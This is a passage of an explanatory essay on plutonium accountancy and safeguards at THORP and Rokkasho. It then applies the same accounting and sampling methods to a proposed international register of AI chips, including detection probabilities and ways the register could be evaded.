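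So the public argued over 29.6 kg that probably reflected measurement error, while a real loss several times larger was building up unreported. Officials were right that the 29.6 kg was not evidence of theft, but it was not evidence against theft either. With a sigma MUF of 59 kg, an annual balance covering the whole leak would have missed even a 160 kg loss about one time in seven.

### The dispute over near-real-time accountancy

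The delay was embarrassing because THORP was supposed to have near-real-time accountancy. British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL), which built and ran the plant, had promoted the method for years. In 1991 a minister told Parliament that the company was developing it to support safeguards at THORP (Hansard, 1991). In *Near Real Time Materials Accountancy at BNFL*, a paper from within the company, Jones called it "vastly superior" to conventional accounting, saying that it detected sudden losses more quickly and controlled slow ones much better. In 2001 officials from BNFL and Euratom told an IAEA symposium that the method was "fully operational" at the plant.

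After the leak, BNFL's review said that accountancy was meant to provide overall balances and was not designed "to track material on a more real time basis". The review recommended a new tracking system that would detect leaks and misdirected material promptly. Lyman, who quotes both statements, concludes that the 2001 claim was a bluff.

The position of the break suggests a less damning explanation, though this is an inference from the plant's layout, not BNFL's own defence. The solution escaped just before the accountancy tank, where the measurement that starts the plutonium accounts for the rest of the plant is made. The lost solution never entered those accounts, so every later balance could still close. Foulkes, in *Production and Verification of Materials Measurement Data for Near Real Time Accountancy*, another BNFL paper, says the company adopted the method because of the large amount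 of plutonium in process. This suggests the method was meant for the chemical separation area downstream of the tanks. If the weekly tests covered only that area, they could have worked perfectly and still raised no alarm. Tokai's accounts also began at the input tank and missed plutonium that never reached it.

On this reading, "bluff" is too strong a word, but the claim was still misleading because outsiders would have taken "fully operational" in THORP to mean operational throughout the plant. BNFL had repeated the boast in February 2005, when it described THORP's statistical controls as the most advanced in the world.

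The plant already had the data for a faster check. Its control computer recorded how much liquid left the tank upstream and how much arrived in the accountancy tank. The two volumes increasingly differed during the leak, but nobody routinely compared them. Burrows and colleagues say the gap would have been noticeable only once the leak was large, close to the time of its discovery. The campaign results cast some doubt on that. If fuel flowed steadily and the plant lost 9% of it after 15 January, as in the third campaign, it must already have been losing about 2.3% from September to mid-January for the second campaign's total to reach 3%. If half the flow went to the damaged tank, roughly one cubic metre was missing from every 23 sent there. An operator comparing the two tanks batch by batch could probably have noticed that in the autumn.

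Euratom's inspectors did no better, as far as Lyman could tell, although they could see the operator's accounts and ran their own statistical tests on process data. In February 2006 the European Commission, which is responsible for Euratom safeguards, formally warned the operator that its accounting and reporting broke the rules. The Commission's *Decision 2006/626* (2006) covered all of Sellafield, including THORP, and did not find that any material had been lost or diverted. Accountancy Age's *Accounting at Sellafield attacked over ‘lost’ plutonium* linked the warning to the 29.6 kg, but Romanowicz wrote for edie that the 29.6 kg had not directly prompted the warning. A Commission spokesman told her that Sellafield had failed to send all the required information on time and had not reported technical changes to the plant.

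## Rokkasho: the safeguards built around the accounting limit

At Rokkasho, in northern Japan, IAEA software automatically uses readings from about 90 tanks to make the tank-to-tank comparison that staff at THORP neglected. The software is part of a safeguards system for a plant whose annual balance could reliably detect only plutonium losses of about 246 kg or more. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009), an Oak Ridge National Laboratory report, lists more than 50 measuring and monitoring systems and about 70 cameras. The operator, Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited (JNFL), has so far reprocessed fuel there only in tests, so nobody has seen the safeguards system work at full throughput.

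### Planning for a known shortfall

The IAEA had learned at Tokai how hard it is to add safeguards to a finished plant. Inspectors there knew too little about how the process ran, and the operator could not supply reliable error estimates for its measurements. Specialists studied near-real-time accountancy (NRTA) at Tokai from 1978, but the agency did not start using it until 1991.

The agency started work on safeguards for Rokkasho in 1987, six years before construction began. From 1988 to 1992, LASCAR ("Large Scale Reprocessing"), a largely Japanese-funded forum of more than 50 experts, worked out what safeguards such a plant would need. It recommended NRTA, an on-site laboratory, unattended monitoring, and seals and cameras wherever possible. Because money and space were limited, it also accepted that inspectors would sometimes have to rely on the operator's instruments.

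According to Ehinger and Johnson, people always recognised that the available measurements had "inadequate sensitivity and reliability" to detect the diversion of a significant quantity statistically. The safeguards designers therefore supplemented accounting with checks on whether the operator was running the plant as declared. Besides using a material balance to look for missing plutonium, inspectors look for the things a diverter would have to do to remove it, such as draining a tank at an odd time or taking a canister through the wrong door.

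### From the storage pond to the input tank

Spent fuel arrives as intact assemblies, so inspectors begin with item accounting. Twelve cameras cover the storage ponds from above. Inspectors use six more underwater cameras to check that transport casks leave empty and that nobody shields the radiation detectors in the unloading canals. They can tell from the neutron and gamma signals whether fuel is moving in or out. An object that emits gamma rays but no neutrons is a used reactor component, not fuel. More cameras and detectors built into the cell walls track each assembly to the machine that chops it up.

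At Tokai, plutonium had been lost between the chopping machine and the input tank without entering the plant's balance. Rokkasho's cameras and detectors can show that every assembly reached the chopping machine, but not how much plutonium each one contained. Reactor calculations of that amount are uncertain by 5 to 10% (Frey, Bakel and colleagues, 2011, *A dissolver diversion scenario illustrating the value of process monitoring*).

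Someone could also leave plutonium undissolved in the hulls and recover it later. Neutron counters measure the plutonium in the hulls, but only roughly. They detect neutrons from curium-244, and analysts convert the count to an amount of plutonium using the ratio of plutonium to curium in the dissolved fuel. Ehinger and Johnson note that specialists still disagree about whether the ratio is the same in undissolved fuel.

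The first accurate measurement takes place in the input tank. Japanese engineers studied an exact copy of the tank before installing the real one, but a serious flaw emerged only during commissioning. Air bubbles were collecting under the sheaths that steadied the measuring tubes, which made the pressure readings wrong. At the IAEA's request, the operator cut the sheaths away, at great cost. Otherwise, they could have biased the measured volume of every batch.

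### Tank levels and samples

The IAEA and the Japanese state have their own pressure instruments connected to the operator's measuring tubes in the 12 most important tanks. During commissioning, these instruments measured volume to within 0.05%, about half the systematic error at the Japanese conversion plant that Hosoma described. At Rokkasho's design capacity, a systematic error of 0.05% still amounts to 3.75 kg of plutonium a year, more than the 2.4 kg allowed for the entire balance if inspectors are to detect an 8 kg loss reliably.

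For 80 less important tanks and vessels, inspectors mainly receive a copy of the signal from the operator's instruments. Software picks out each filling, emptying or transfer and compares it with a stored pattern of normal operation. It also checks whether the volume that left one tank arrived in the next, and raises an alarm if either check finds a mismatch.

Comparing tank measurements batch by batch catches some losses that an annual balance would miss. Suppose a year's 7,500 kg of plutonium passes through the plant in 140 equal batches of about 54 kg. If someone diverts 8 kg from one batch, 15% of the solution fails to reach the receiving tank. Two tanks that are each accurate to 0.05% can be compared to within about 0.07%, so the gap is unmistakable. If the diverter replaces the missing volume with acid, the density will probably be wrong, and the instruments measure density too.

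But if a diverter takes the 8 kg evenly from all 140 batches, each loses only 0.11%. A small, constant calibration difference between the two tanks could hide that loss all year. Solution monitoring therefore has the same weakness as frequent balances against protracted diversion.

Inspectors also need samples to determine how much plutonium the solution contains. They share the operator's sampling network, which has 23 remotely operated benches in six buildings. Each bench can draw from up to 24 vessels. Sample jugs travel to and from the benches through pneumatic tubes at 20 metres a second. The inspectors' own sensors track the jugs and time each trip, which would reveal a detour or delay.

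The samples go to an on-site laboratory. Its results are as good as those of the IAEA's laboratory near Vienna and arrive sooner, because nobody has to dry, pack and ship radioactive samples there. The on-site laboratory also gives inspectors a concentration measurement independent of the operator's analysis, which solution monitoring cannot provide.

### Powder, canisters and what a seal adds

Rokkasho turns plutonium solution and uranium into mixed-oxide powder, the same kind of material that built up unmeasured in the gloveboxes at Tokai. The plant has 142 neutron detectors on its gloveboxes to estimate the plutonium inside, both while the line is running and after staff have cleaned it out for an inventory. Engineers calibrated the detectors with known amounts of plutonium.

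The powder then goes into canisters that hold three cans each. An unattended station photographs the canister's number, weighs it to within 0.042%, and measures its neutrons and gamma rays. Neutron detectors and eight cameras along two routes track the canister to the store. There, inspectors rely on two separate forms of containment and surveillance. Cameras cover the storage pits, neutron detectors cover the entrances, and a metal seal secures the back door.

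These safeguards keep the error in the first measurement out of later balances, though they don't make that measurement more accurate. Suppose a store holds 2,000 kg of plutonium, measured with a standard error of 20 kg. If staff remeasure everything a year later with an independent error of the same size, the two totals will typically differ by about 28 kg even if nobody has touched the store. If seals and cameras show that the canisters have not moved, inspectors can enter the old value in both the opening and the closing inventory, and its error cancels.

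The store may still hold 20 kg more or less than recorded. If someone removed plutonium before the canisters were filled, or underfilled a canister and made the measuring station register it as full, sealing the canisters would not correct the records. Containment and surveillance can therefore replace repeated measurements of stored material, but they cannot show how much plutonium flowed through the plant.

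Counters also estimate the plutonium in canisters of vitrified waste, which is liquid waste melted into glass. They compare slow and fast neutrons to confirm that the canisters contain no water and so hold glass. Plutonium in glass is practically irretrievable, so the IAEA can stop safeguarding it, but liquid waste must remain under safeguards.

### Inventories every ten days and checks on the building

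The sampling system at Rokkasho could not draw from many tanks at once, so the IAEA could not get enough random samples for a monthly inventory at the moment the books closed. It adapted NRTA by taking an inventory about every ten days, with fewer samples each time, and chose moments when most of the plutonium was in tanks it could check. The operator built scale models of the extraction equipment and the plutonium evaporator to work out formulas for the amount of plutonium inside them.

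At design capacity, about 205 kg of plutonium would pass through the plant in ten days. With a 1% flow error and the 1.6 kg inventory error from the weekly example, sigma MUF would be about 3.1 kg and E about 10 kg. An inspector who limits false alarms to 5% a year would detect an abrupt loss of 8 kg roughly 36% of the time. A slow loss would be harder to detect, as in the Barnwell calculation.

Such balances also include holdup, because staff do not clean out the process first. Nakahara, Kikuchi and colleagues at Japan's Nuclear Material Control Center simulated this problem for a large mixed-oxide fuel plant in *Features of statistical tests adopted in the Near Real Time Accountancy system*. They expect tests to be more sensitive if analysts first remove the unknown bias from each balance. Simulations by Avenhaus and colleagues showed that this correction can also remove the signs of a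 steady theft.

All the monitoring depends on inspectors knowing where the pipes go. A state could bypass the instruments with one undeclared pipe, so inspectors compared the building with its drawings during construction. They traced critical pipe runs and checked cells at random just before workers sealed them. They also used a laser rangefinder to make a three-dimensional digital image of the interior, so that later scans could reveal changes. But they could not check every feature, and in 2009 the laser still needed modification before anyone could take it back into cells that had become contaminated.

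### The MUF from the active tests

JNFL ran the plant with real spent fuel from 2006 to 2008. CNIC published a balance for 2007 covering the plant from separation and purification to storage. This part of the plant started the year with 737 kg of plutonium, separated another 1,880 kg, and ended with 2,612 kg. Decay, MUF and transfers to waste together reduced the stock by about 6 kg.

The MUF entry appears to be −1.3 kg. A minus sign in this table means a reduction in stock, so staff found 1.3 kg less than was on the books. In the balance equation used so far, that is a MUF of +1.3 kg. No item in the breakdown is larger than 2.7 kg, so MUF was small however the table is read.

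Neither CNIC's table nor Ehinger and Johnson's report gives a sigma MUF for Rokkasho or a detection probability for the system as a whole. Applying the IAEA's 1% to the plutonium separated that year gives a sigma MUF of about 19 kg. With an error that large, a plant with no missing plutonium would have a MUF within 1.3 kg of zero only about one year in eighteen. The true error may therefore have been smaller, which is plausible because this balance starts after the head end, where the hardest measurements are made. If the error was 19 kg, a loss of up to about 32 kg would still be compatible with the result.

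### Whether process monitoring fills the gap

Frey and colleagues, mostly from American national laboratories, wrote that at plants like Rokkasho the probability of detecting an 8 kg loss is low even with the most optimistic NRTA methods in use. One of them was Ehinger, who had described Rokkasho's safeguards two years earlier. Specialists on both sides of the argument thus agree that accounting falls short. They differ over how much process monitoring, the continuous checking of tank levels, temperatures, flows and similar data, makes up for it.

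Frey and colleagues tested the idea on the dissolver, where chopped fuel soaks in hot nitric acid. In their scenario, an operator deliberately leaves a little fuel undissolved so that 8 kg of plutonium leaves with the hulls over 90 working days. They calculated that this would require fairly large changes in temperature, acid strength or soaking time, which ordinary instruments could easily detect.

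*Status Report for Development of Advanced Process Monitoring Concepts for IAEA Safeguards* (Burr, DeMuth and colleagues, 2012) gives less reassuring details. In its model plant, which dissolves 53 kg of plutonium a day, 99.9% of the fuel normally dissolves. To divert 8 kg in 90 days, the operator would have to lower that to about 99.7%. Detecting this from the density of the solution would require an instrument accurate to better than 0.04%. In another example, acid that was 8% weaker and about one degree cooler reduced dissolution to 99.5%. At that rate, 8 kg would accumulate in about 38 days. Instruments can measure such changes, but Frey and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had yet established how well the instruments would perform over long periods in a plant, or how inspectors would authenticate the data.

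Burr and colleagues also give a formula for combining the two kinds of evidence. If accounting detects a particular diversion with probability A and process monitoring detects it with probability M, and the two are independent, then

P = 1 − (1 − A)(1 − M)

The table applies this to detection probabilities calculated earlier for an 8 kg loss at a plant of Rokkasho's size. The 50% figure for process monitoring is only an illustration.

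| Accounting method and type of loss | Accounting alone | Combined, if monitoring detects 50% | Monitoring needed for 95% combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual balance | 6% | 53% | 95% |
| Weekly balances, slow loss, independent flow errors | 18% | 59% | 94% |
| Weekly balances, abrupt loss, smaller inventory error | 46% | 73% | 91% |

Monitoring can greatly improve detection, but to reach the IAEA's usual 95% detection probability, it would have to provide nearly all of that probability by itself. Even a large improvement in the accounts hardly lowers the figures in the last column. Burr and colleagues concede that nobody had developed a good measure of how much process monitoring contributes, so M was unknown for a real plant. They had hoped to learn from the test removals at Barnwell, but problems with the data made the tests less useful than expected.

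The formula also fails if both methods use the same instruments. At Rokkasho, the same pressure readings can be used to calculate tank volumes for the accounts and to monitor the solutions, so one faulty or falsified reading could distort both. Burr and colleagues were developing other methods for such cases.

The false-alarm rate was also unsettled. If the software tested 92 tanks once a day and each test had a one in 10,000 chance of a false alarm, inspectors would face about three false alarms a year, few enough to investigate. With a one in 100 chance, they would face more than 300, and staff might start to ignore the alarms, as THORP's staff did with the sump gauge.

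Process monitoring therefore addresses part of the critics' case. It makes a sudden diversion considerably harder and gives inspectors clues about where to look, but nobody has shown that it gives a 95% chance of detecting 8 kg taken slowly.

### Cooperation and control of the instruments

Members of the team that developed the safeguards called "open and full cooperation between all parties" the most important reason for their success. Lyman, who quotes them, regards this reliance on cooperation as a weakness, because the system would probably fail in a country that did not want to cooperate. Much of what Ehinger and Johnson describe supports his view. The IAEA needed early access to drawings, permission to witness tank calibrations, and an operator willing to build scale models and cut up its own input tank. A hostile government could refuse all this. The refusal would be a warning, but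 inspectors still would not know how much plutonium was missing.

Lyman also objects that the IAEA shares its on-site laboratory with the plant's operator, which creates opportunities for tampering. Ehinger and Johnson say the IAEA shares it with the Japanese state's inspectors instead. Their account is later and more detailed, so it is probably right. But the objection remains, because a state planning a diversion could direct its own inspectors to tamper. Ehinger and Johnson acknowledge this danger and want each party to be able to reach independent results. They also want assurance that the state cannot use its knowledge of the systems to help the operator defeat them.

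The designers reduced the risk with tamper-indicating enclosures, encryption, seals and unannounced samples. They also compared data from neighbouring tanks, so a forger would have to alter many readings consistently. The operator has to declare its figures before it sees the inspectors' measurements, so that it can't adjust its figures to match.

These protections cost a great deal, partly because most of the instruments came without them. The IAEA dropped plans for joint use of one system that measures waste drums because authentication was too expensive. Sharing was meant to save money, but Ehinger and Johnson concluded that it might have been cheaper for the IAEA to own and control the equipment. They recommend separate instruments wherever the plant has room. Their advice on control comes close to Lyman's criticism.

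Lyman noted in 2005 that he had seen no report claiming the system could meet the IAEA's detection goals. Ehinger and Johnson say that the IAEA had to introduce the extra measures to meet its goals, which implies that the combination might succeed, but they give no figure to support this. They rely instead on the number and variety of obstacles a diverter would face, and they call well-trained inspectors inside the plant the most valuable resource. That is a reasonable way to design safeguards, but it does not give another government the numerical assurance that the 8 kg goal seems to offer.

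### Still unfinished in 2026

Rokkasho was not operating commercially in September 2026. Construction began in 1993, with completion planned for 1997. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Rokkasho redux* (2024) lists vitrification problems during the 2006–2008 tests and the new safety rules that followed the 2011 Fukushima accident. In August 2024 JNFL postponed completion for the 27th time, to the fiscal year ending in March 2027. One major reason was a review of the ground model used in the earthquake design, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant delayed until at least 2027* (2024).

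The new date is in doubt. Jiji Press' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026) quoted the governor of Aomori prefecture, where the plant stands, as saying in May that it "will definitely be delayed" again. The national government insisted that the deadline had not changed. In June Kansai Electric Power, one of the utilities waiting to send fuel there, also reported no change, though JNFL needed another three to four months to prepare an amended design application. On 7 September the Nuclear Regulation Authority told JNFL to keep working on the application and to settle how it would carry out inspections and a trial run before completion. These instructions did not include any change to IAEA safeguards.

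The delays have also added to the cost. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Rokkasho costs rise again* (2025) attributes the latest increase to new safety requirements, the upkeep of the idle plant and updated economic indicators. Utilities pay a fee whether or not the plant runs, so electricity customers bear the cost of the delays.

Even if JNFL meets the March 2027 deadline, it does not plan to start chopping fuel until the second half of the following fiscal year. The first two columns of figures below come from JNFL's provisional operating plan for 2026 to 2030. The rest come from applying the IAEA's 1% error to an annual balance.

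| Fiscal year | Fuel reprocessed | Plutonium recovered | Sigma MUF | E | Probability of detecting an 8 kg loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | None | None | – | – | – |
| 2027 | 70 tonnes | 0.6 tonnes | 6 kg | 20 kg | 38% |
| 2028 | 170 tonnes | 1.4 tonnes | 14 kg | 46 kg | 14% |
| 2029 | 90 tonnes | 0.7 tonnes | 7 kg | 23 kg | 31% |
| 2030 | 400 tonnes | 3.2 tonnes | 32 kg | 105 kg | 8% |

The early years would give inspectors a chance to test the system while the accounts are still fairly sensitive. They may first have to redo some of the tank calibrations it relies on. These date from before the 2006 tests and, unless the operator has repeated them, will be more than twenty years old when fuel is next dissolved. Engineers did many of the originals with equipment inside cells that are now closed. Ehinger and Johnson warn that for later calibrations, engineers will have to feed liquid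 in from accessible aisles, sometimes through different pipes, which makes the original conditions harder to reproduce.

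## A declared fleet of AI chips counted by serial number

At Rokkasho, inspectors depend on how accurately engineers calibrated the tanks. Counting AI chips requires no calibration, because an inspector only has to establish that each chip is there and is the one listed in the records. Suppose a state declares one million AI chips, each equivalent to one H100, to an international inspectorate. If the state has told the truth and kept good records, inspectors could find every chip and end with a difference of exactly zero between the records and their count, which they can't expect at a large plutonium plant.

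No such inspectorate exists, but several proposals describe how one could keep its accounts. The text below notes which calculations come from those proposals. The others apply nuclear formulas or simple arithmetic to this imaginary fleet, with assumed rates of failure, movement and error.

### What the register would contain

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) sketches a system to show that methods already used in nuclear arms control could keep track of chips, but does not recommend that states adopt it. Each state would give an international body the location, technical specifications and unique identifier of every cutting-edge AI chip, and keep the list up to date. Chips would be allowed only in factories, data centres, stores, destruction facilities or, for a limited time, in transit between them. Inspectors would pick identifiers from the list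 at random, and the operator would have to produce those chips.

Inspectors would also count the chips in a server room and look up some of their serial numbers in the register. This check finds unlisted chips, while looking for registered chips in the room finds missing ones. Comparing totals is not enough, because a site with 1,000 chips missing and 1,000 unlisted chips has the right total. Baker would also have inspectors watch the exits, in case staff move unlisted chips from room to room ahead of them.

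*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) turns similar ideas into a draft treaty. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban large training runs and put nearly all AI chips in monitored sites. Each state would submit a register of its chips within 120 days and update it at least every 90 days. Before moving any chips, a state would give 14 days' notice and wait for approval, and inspectors could watch the move. A broken chip would count as a working one until the coalition certified its destruction.

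In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose checking the owners and locations of random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction, perhaps exempting people who own only a few. They think a register of individual chips would help but is not strictly necessary, since companies could declare whole clusters instead. Without serial numbers, though, inspectors would find it much harder to tell whether the chips in a building today are the ones they saw last year.

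### The errors that are left

Two inspectors who carefully count the chips in a rack will agree on the number, so sigma MUF is zero. Analysts may disagree about how many H100s a newer chip is worth, but that does not affect the count.

The records can still contain errors. If 0.1% of the entries are wrong, inspectors will not find 1,000 of the million chips where the register lists them. Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to keep a cluster of more than 16 H100s outside a monitored site, so the discrepancy is over 60 times that limit. By this comparison, a very good chip register does worse than the large reprocessing plant at Rokkasho, where sigma MUF at design capacity is about nine times the significant quantity.

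But each of the 1,000 chips has a serial number, a type, a last recorded position and a delivery record, so staff can look for it. They may find it two racks away, or find that someone typed two digits in the wrong order. Nobody can trace a missing gram of plutonium this way, because nothing distinguishes it from any other gram and it may only be a measurement error. Tracing could in principle reduce the 1,000 discrepancies to the chips that are actually gone. But if staff explained only 95% of the discrepancies, 50 chips would still be unaccounted for, enough for a cluster three times the limit.

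Many of the wrong entries would probably come from repairs. If 5% of the fleet fails and is replaced each year, staff must record 50,000 removals and 50,000 installations. Errors in 1% of those entries would produce the 1,000 discrepancies. A state could also report working chips as broken and keep them, much as a plutonium plant can overstate how much plutonium it throws away. False reports are easier to check for chips, because inspectors can ask to see each broken one and read its serial number. Baker suggests that inspectors watch the chips being destroyed, in person or by camera, or that the owner store old chips until they are obsolete.

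An operator can explain a missing chip by telling inspectors that it has just left for another site. If 100,000 chips change sites each year and each journey takes two weeks, about 3,800 are in transit at any time. Baker proposes requiring each site to keep a chip for a minimum period after it arrives, so that inspectors who visit during that period know it should still be there.

Copied identifiers and dummies are harder to deal with because they are designed to pass inspection. If the identifier is only a printed label, a state can copy it, stick the copy on a broken or older chip and take the original elsewhere, and the register will still match what inspectors see. The IAEA has the same problem when an operator half-empties a drum and leaves the records alone. In both cases, inspectors have to test the object itself. For a chip, that could mean running a calculation that a dummy or an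 older model could not finish in time, or verifying the chip's identity through a secret key stored inside it.

### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors can sample the fleet with the formula that the IAEA uses for cans of plutonium. If they check n chips out of N at random, the probability that all of r absent chips escape the sample is about (1 − n/N)^r. Setting this equal to β, the accepted chance of missing them all, gives

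n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/r))

For a 95% chance (β = 5%) of finding at least one of 1,000 absent chips, inspectors need about 3,000 checks. If only 16 are absent, they need about 171,000. Baker's formula, which allows inspectors to pick the same chip twice, gives about 187,000 with 16 absent. In his example, the world stock is 2.5 billion chips and a violation needs between 10,000 and 100,000 of them. For a 90% chance of detection, inspectors would have to examine 58,000 chips a year if a violation needs 100,000 chips, and 580,000 if it needs 10,000.

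By Baker's rough estimate, the IAEA examines about 140,000 items a year worldwide, and it verifies some 25,000 seals. Looking for 16 missing chips in one state's fleet would therefore take about as many checks as the agency makes worldwide in a year, while looking for 1,000 would take less than 2% as many.

The sample grows in proportion to the fleet, so ten million chips would need 30,000 or 1.7 million checks. A larger fleet means more work for inspectors, but enough checks will still find the missing chips, whereas plutonium accounting becomes less sensitive as the amount of material grows. Baker assumes that examining one chip puts 100 chips out of use for a day. If inspectors checked all the chips in each group of 100 on the same day, even a complete annual count would put each chip out of use for only one day, or about 0.3% of the fleet's computing time.

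Innocent errors make the samples harder to interpret. If 0.1% of entries are wrong, a sample of 3,000 will contain about three discrepancies even if nobody has taken a chip, so inspectors cannot treat each one as a diversion. In a sample of 171,000, they would find about 171 innocent discrepancies and, if someone had taken 16 chips, about three caused by the missing chips. They would have to trace all of them and could not dismiss the few that nobody could explain, because those might include the three real ones.

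The formula also assumes that inspectors always recognise when a chip is missing. If a dummy has replaced the chip and a check exposes it with probability q, the sample must be 1/q times as large. At q = 50%, the 171,000 checks become about 341,000. At q = 10%, even checking the entire fleet would miss all 16 dummies almost one time in five. If inspectors never detect a copied label, checking more chips doesn't help. A better test of whether a chip is genuine can therefore improve detection more than a larger sample.

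### No agreed significant quantity

The IAEA can set a goal of 8 kg because a bomb needs a minimum amount of plutonium, no matter how long its maker takes. AI training has no minimum number of chips, since a developer with half as many can often do the same training in twice the time. Setting a threshold for chips therefore partly means deciding how long a violation should take.

Scher and colleagues chose a threshold of 16 H100s partly on this basis. Their draft requires monitoring for training runs above 10²² operations and bans those above 10²⁴. They calculate that 16 H100s, running at 50% of their peak speed in a low-precision number format, would reach 10²² operations in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ in two years. They also wanted a threshold that hobbyists would not cross by accident, and 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They accept that the threshold might have to fall to 8 H100s, although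 a lower threshold would be harder to enforce.

Other proposals are far more permissive. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight, four of which focus on verification methods and set no threshold. Two of the others, both from 2025, limit computing speed. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would require a licence above 10¹⁷ operations a second and ban clusters above 10¹⁹. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* sets both limits ten times higher. The table below converts these limits to approximate numbers of H100s, at about 10¹⁵ operations a second for each chip. The last column applies the sampling formula to the fleet of one million.

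| Size in H100s | Where the figure comes from | Checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one absent chip |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Possible later limit, Scher and colleagues | 312,000 |
| 16 | Limit for unmonitored clusters, Scher and colleagues | 171,000 |
| 100 | Licence threshold, *A Narrow Path* | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | Licence threshold, *Keep the Future Human* | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | Ban, *A Narrow Path* | 300 |
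| 100,000 | Ban, *Keep the Future Human* | 30 |

The proposed thresholds range from 16 to 100,000 chips, a factor of more than 6,000. Cochran's figure for the significant quantity, 1 kg, differs from the IAEA's 8 kg by only a factor of eight. The chip proposals differ so much partly because they have different aims. Scher and colleagues want to stop progress towards superintelligence, while Baker and colleagues want to oversee the largest projects and speak only of "thousands" of chips used for several months. Also, nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous system, which Scher and colleagues give as a reason for setting the limits low.

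Any agreed figure would also go out of date. As researchers find more efficient training methods, developers need fewer operations to reach the same capability, so the threshold would have to fall to keep covering that capability. If the requirement halved every year, a limit of 1,000 chips would have to drop to about 16 within six years, and the sample for the same fleet would rise from 3,000 to more than 170,000. The IAEA's 8 kg, by contrast, has not changed since 1977. Baker and colleagues conclude that states probably cannot prevent violations at a fixed level of computing power or capability indefinitely. They think verification can help states understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread.

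A violator could also spread its chips across several sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that several groups of, say, 5,000 chips at different sites might carry out a large training run together. Someone could likewise take a few chips from each of many data centres, as Cochran feared a state might take a little plutonium from several areas of a plant. The sampling formula still works if inspectors draw one random sample from the whole national register. If they judge each site separately, they may need nearly as many checks at each site as that single national sample would require.

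### Frequent declarations and location checks

If inspections are annual, a missing chip can go unnoticed for most of a year. Frequent updates to the register, notices of transfers and automatic location checks could shorten that delay, as near-real-time accountancy does for nuclear material.

How often checks need to happen depends on how quickly someone can use the chips, just as the IAEA's time goals depend on how quickly a state can turn plutonium into bomb parts. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 1,000 H100s would complete a banned training run of 10²⁴ operations in about 12 days. Their register could be up to 90 days old, so an operator could remove the chips after one update, finish the run and return them well before the next. Random inspections might catch this, but 3,000 checks spread evenly over the year would mean 250 a month, with only about a 22% chance of noticing 1,000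 absent chips in any one month.

Location checks could close much of that gap. Scher and Thiergart describe a network of servers that send signals to a chip and time its replies. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 km from the server. The operator can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make the signal travel faster. The method could therefore show that a chip has not left for another continent, but not that it is still in the same building.

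The main weakness of weekly plutonium balances is that they can miss slow theft. Daily location checks on chips would avoid this weakness because stealing slowly would give the thief no statistical advantage. If someone took 1,000 chips at three a day, each would be recorded as missing from the day it was taken, and after a year inspectors would have a list of all 1,000 serial numbers.

False alarms would still be a nuisance. If 0.1% of a million chips were switched off or disconnected on a given day, 1,000 would fail to reply. Inspectors could wait a few days before investigating, but that would give thieves more time. The checks also require an outside connection, which operators of military and intelligence data centres may refuse to allow.

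A more serious weakness is that someone could extract the secret key a chip uses to identify itself, then put another device in the declared data centre to respond in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart noted that the H100 has such a key but thought existing chips were probably not secure enough against the most capable states. In 2025 Baker and colleagues reached a similar view of the security features in current and next-generation chips. Each chip could instead be fitted with a separate secure processor, with both sealed in a case that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart expected this to take one to two years to develop, plus another year to make the devices and fit them to existing chips.

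A November 2024 estimate was that location checks based on timed replies could be ready in two to four years, between late 2026 and late 2028. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on secure governance mechanisms in chips and still thought two to five years was the most relevant estimate. Koopmanschap and Barten wrote in 2026 that methods for monitoring declared chips had "been proposed but are not yet finalized". The international agreements they compared were also still proposals, and Scher and colleagues acknowledged that the political will for theirs did not yet exist. Inspectors with cameras and a list of serial numbers could work with existing technology, but only if a state let them into its data centres.

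### Counting what the chips do

Neither a register nor a location check shows what a chip is computing. A state could keep all million chips in their declared racks and still use some for banned training. To rule this out, inspectors have to account for the chips' computing time, which reintroduces measurement error.

Baker and colleagues describe one method that uses sensors to record the chips' power consumption. Analysts use these readings to estimate how much computing took place, then compare the estimate with the work the operator has declared. Baker and colleagues say this method suits cases in which "significant error bars are acceptable". If the standard error is 1% of the fleet's annual computing, the percentage the IAEA expects for reprocessing, then for a million chips it equals 10,000 chips running all year, and E is about 33,000 chips. At the speed used above, 10,000 chips could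 finish a banned training run in little more than a day.

Counting chips is item accounting, but measuring their use has the same problem of scale as a plutonium balance, because part of the error would be systematic. If analysts overestimate the power a certain kind of work needs, the mistake affects every chip doing that work and grows with the fleet. Baker and colleagues therefore want several independent methods, including devices that sample the data passing between chips, interviews with staff and protection for whistleblowers.

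### Chips that nobody declared

Scher and Thiergart rated a register of chip owners and locations as highly feasible in less than a year. Their optimism is reasonable, because a register needs little new technology and the largest data centres are hard to hide. Scher and colleagues think states could locate those centres within days or weeks, and find smaller ones through compulsory reporting, sales records and interviews with the technicians who build them.

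Koopmanschap and Barten object that if inspectors cannot find hidden sites, they are monitoring only the computing power that owners choose to show them. In the balance equation, the opening inventory is whatever the state declares. If a state has 1,005,000 chips and declares one million, every later balance can close. Inspectors could check the whole register without learning anything about the other 5,000. Tokai's accounts had a similar gap ahead of the input tank.

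The IAEA's experience supports the objection. Baker looked at the four states where the agency investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, it acted mainly or entirely on tips from intelligence agencies. In Iraq, it had special powers after the Gulf War. Routine procedures were not the main reason for any of the four investigations.

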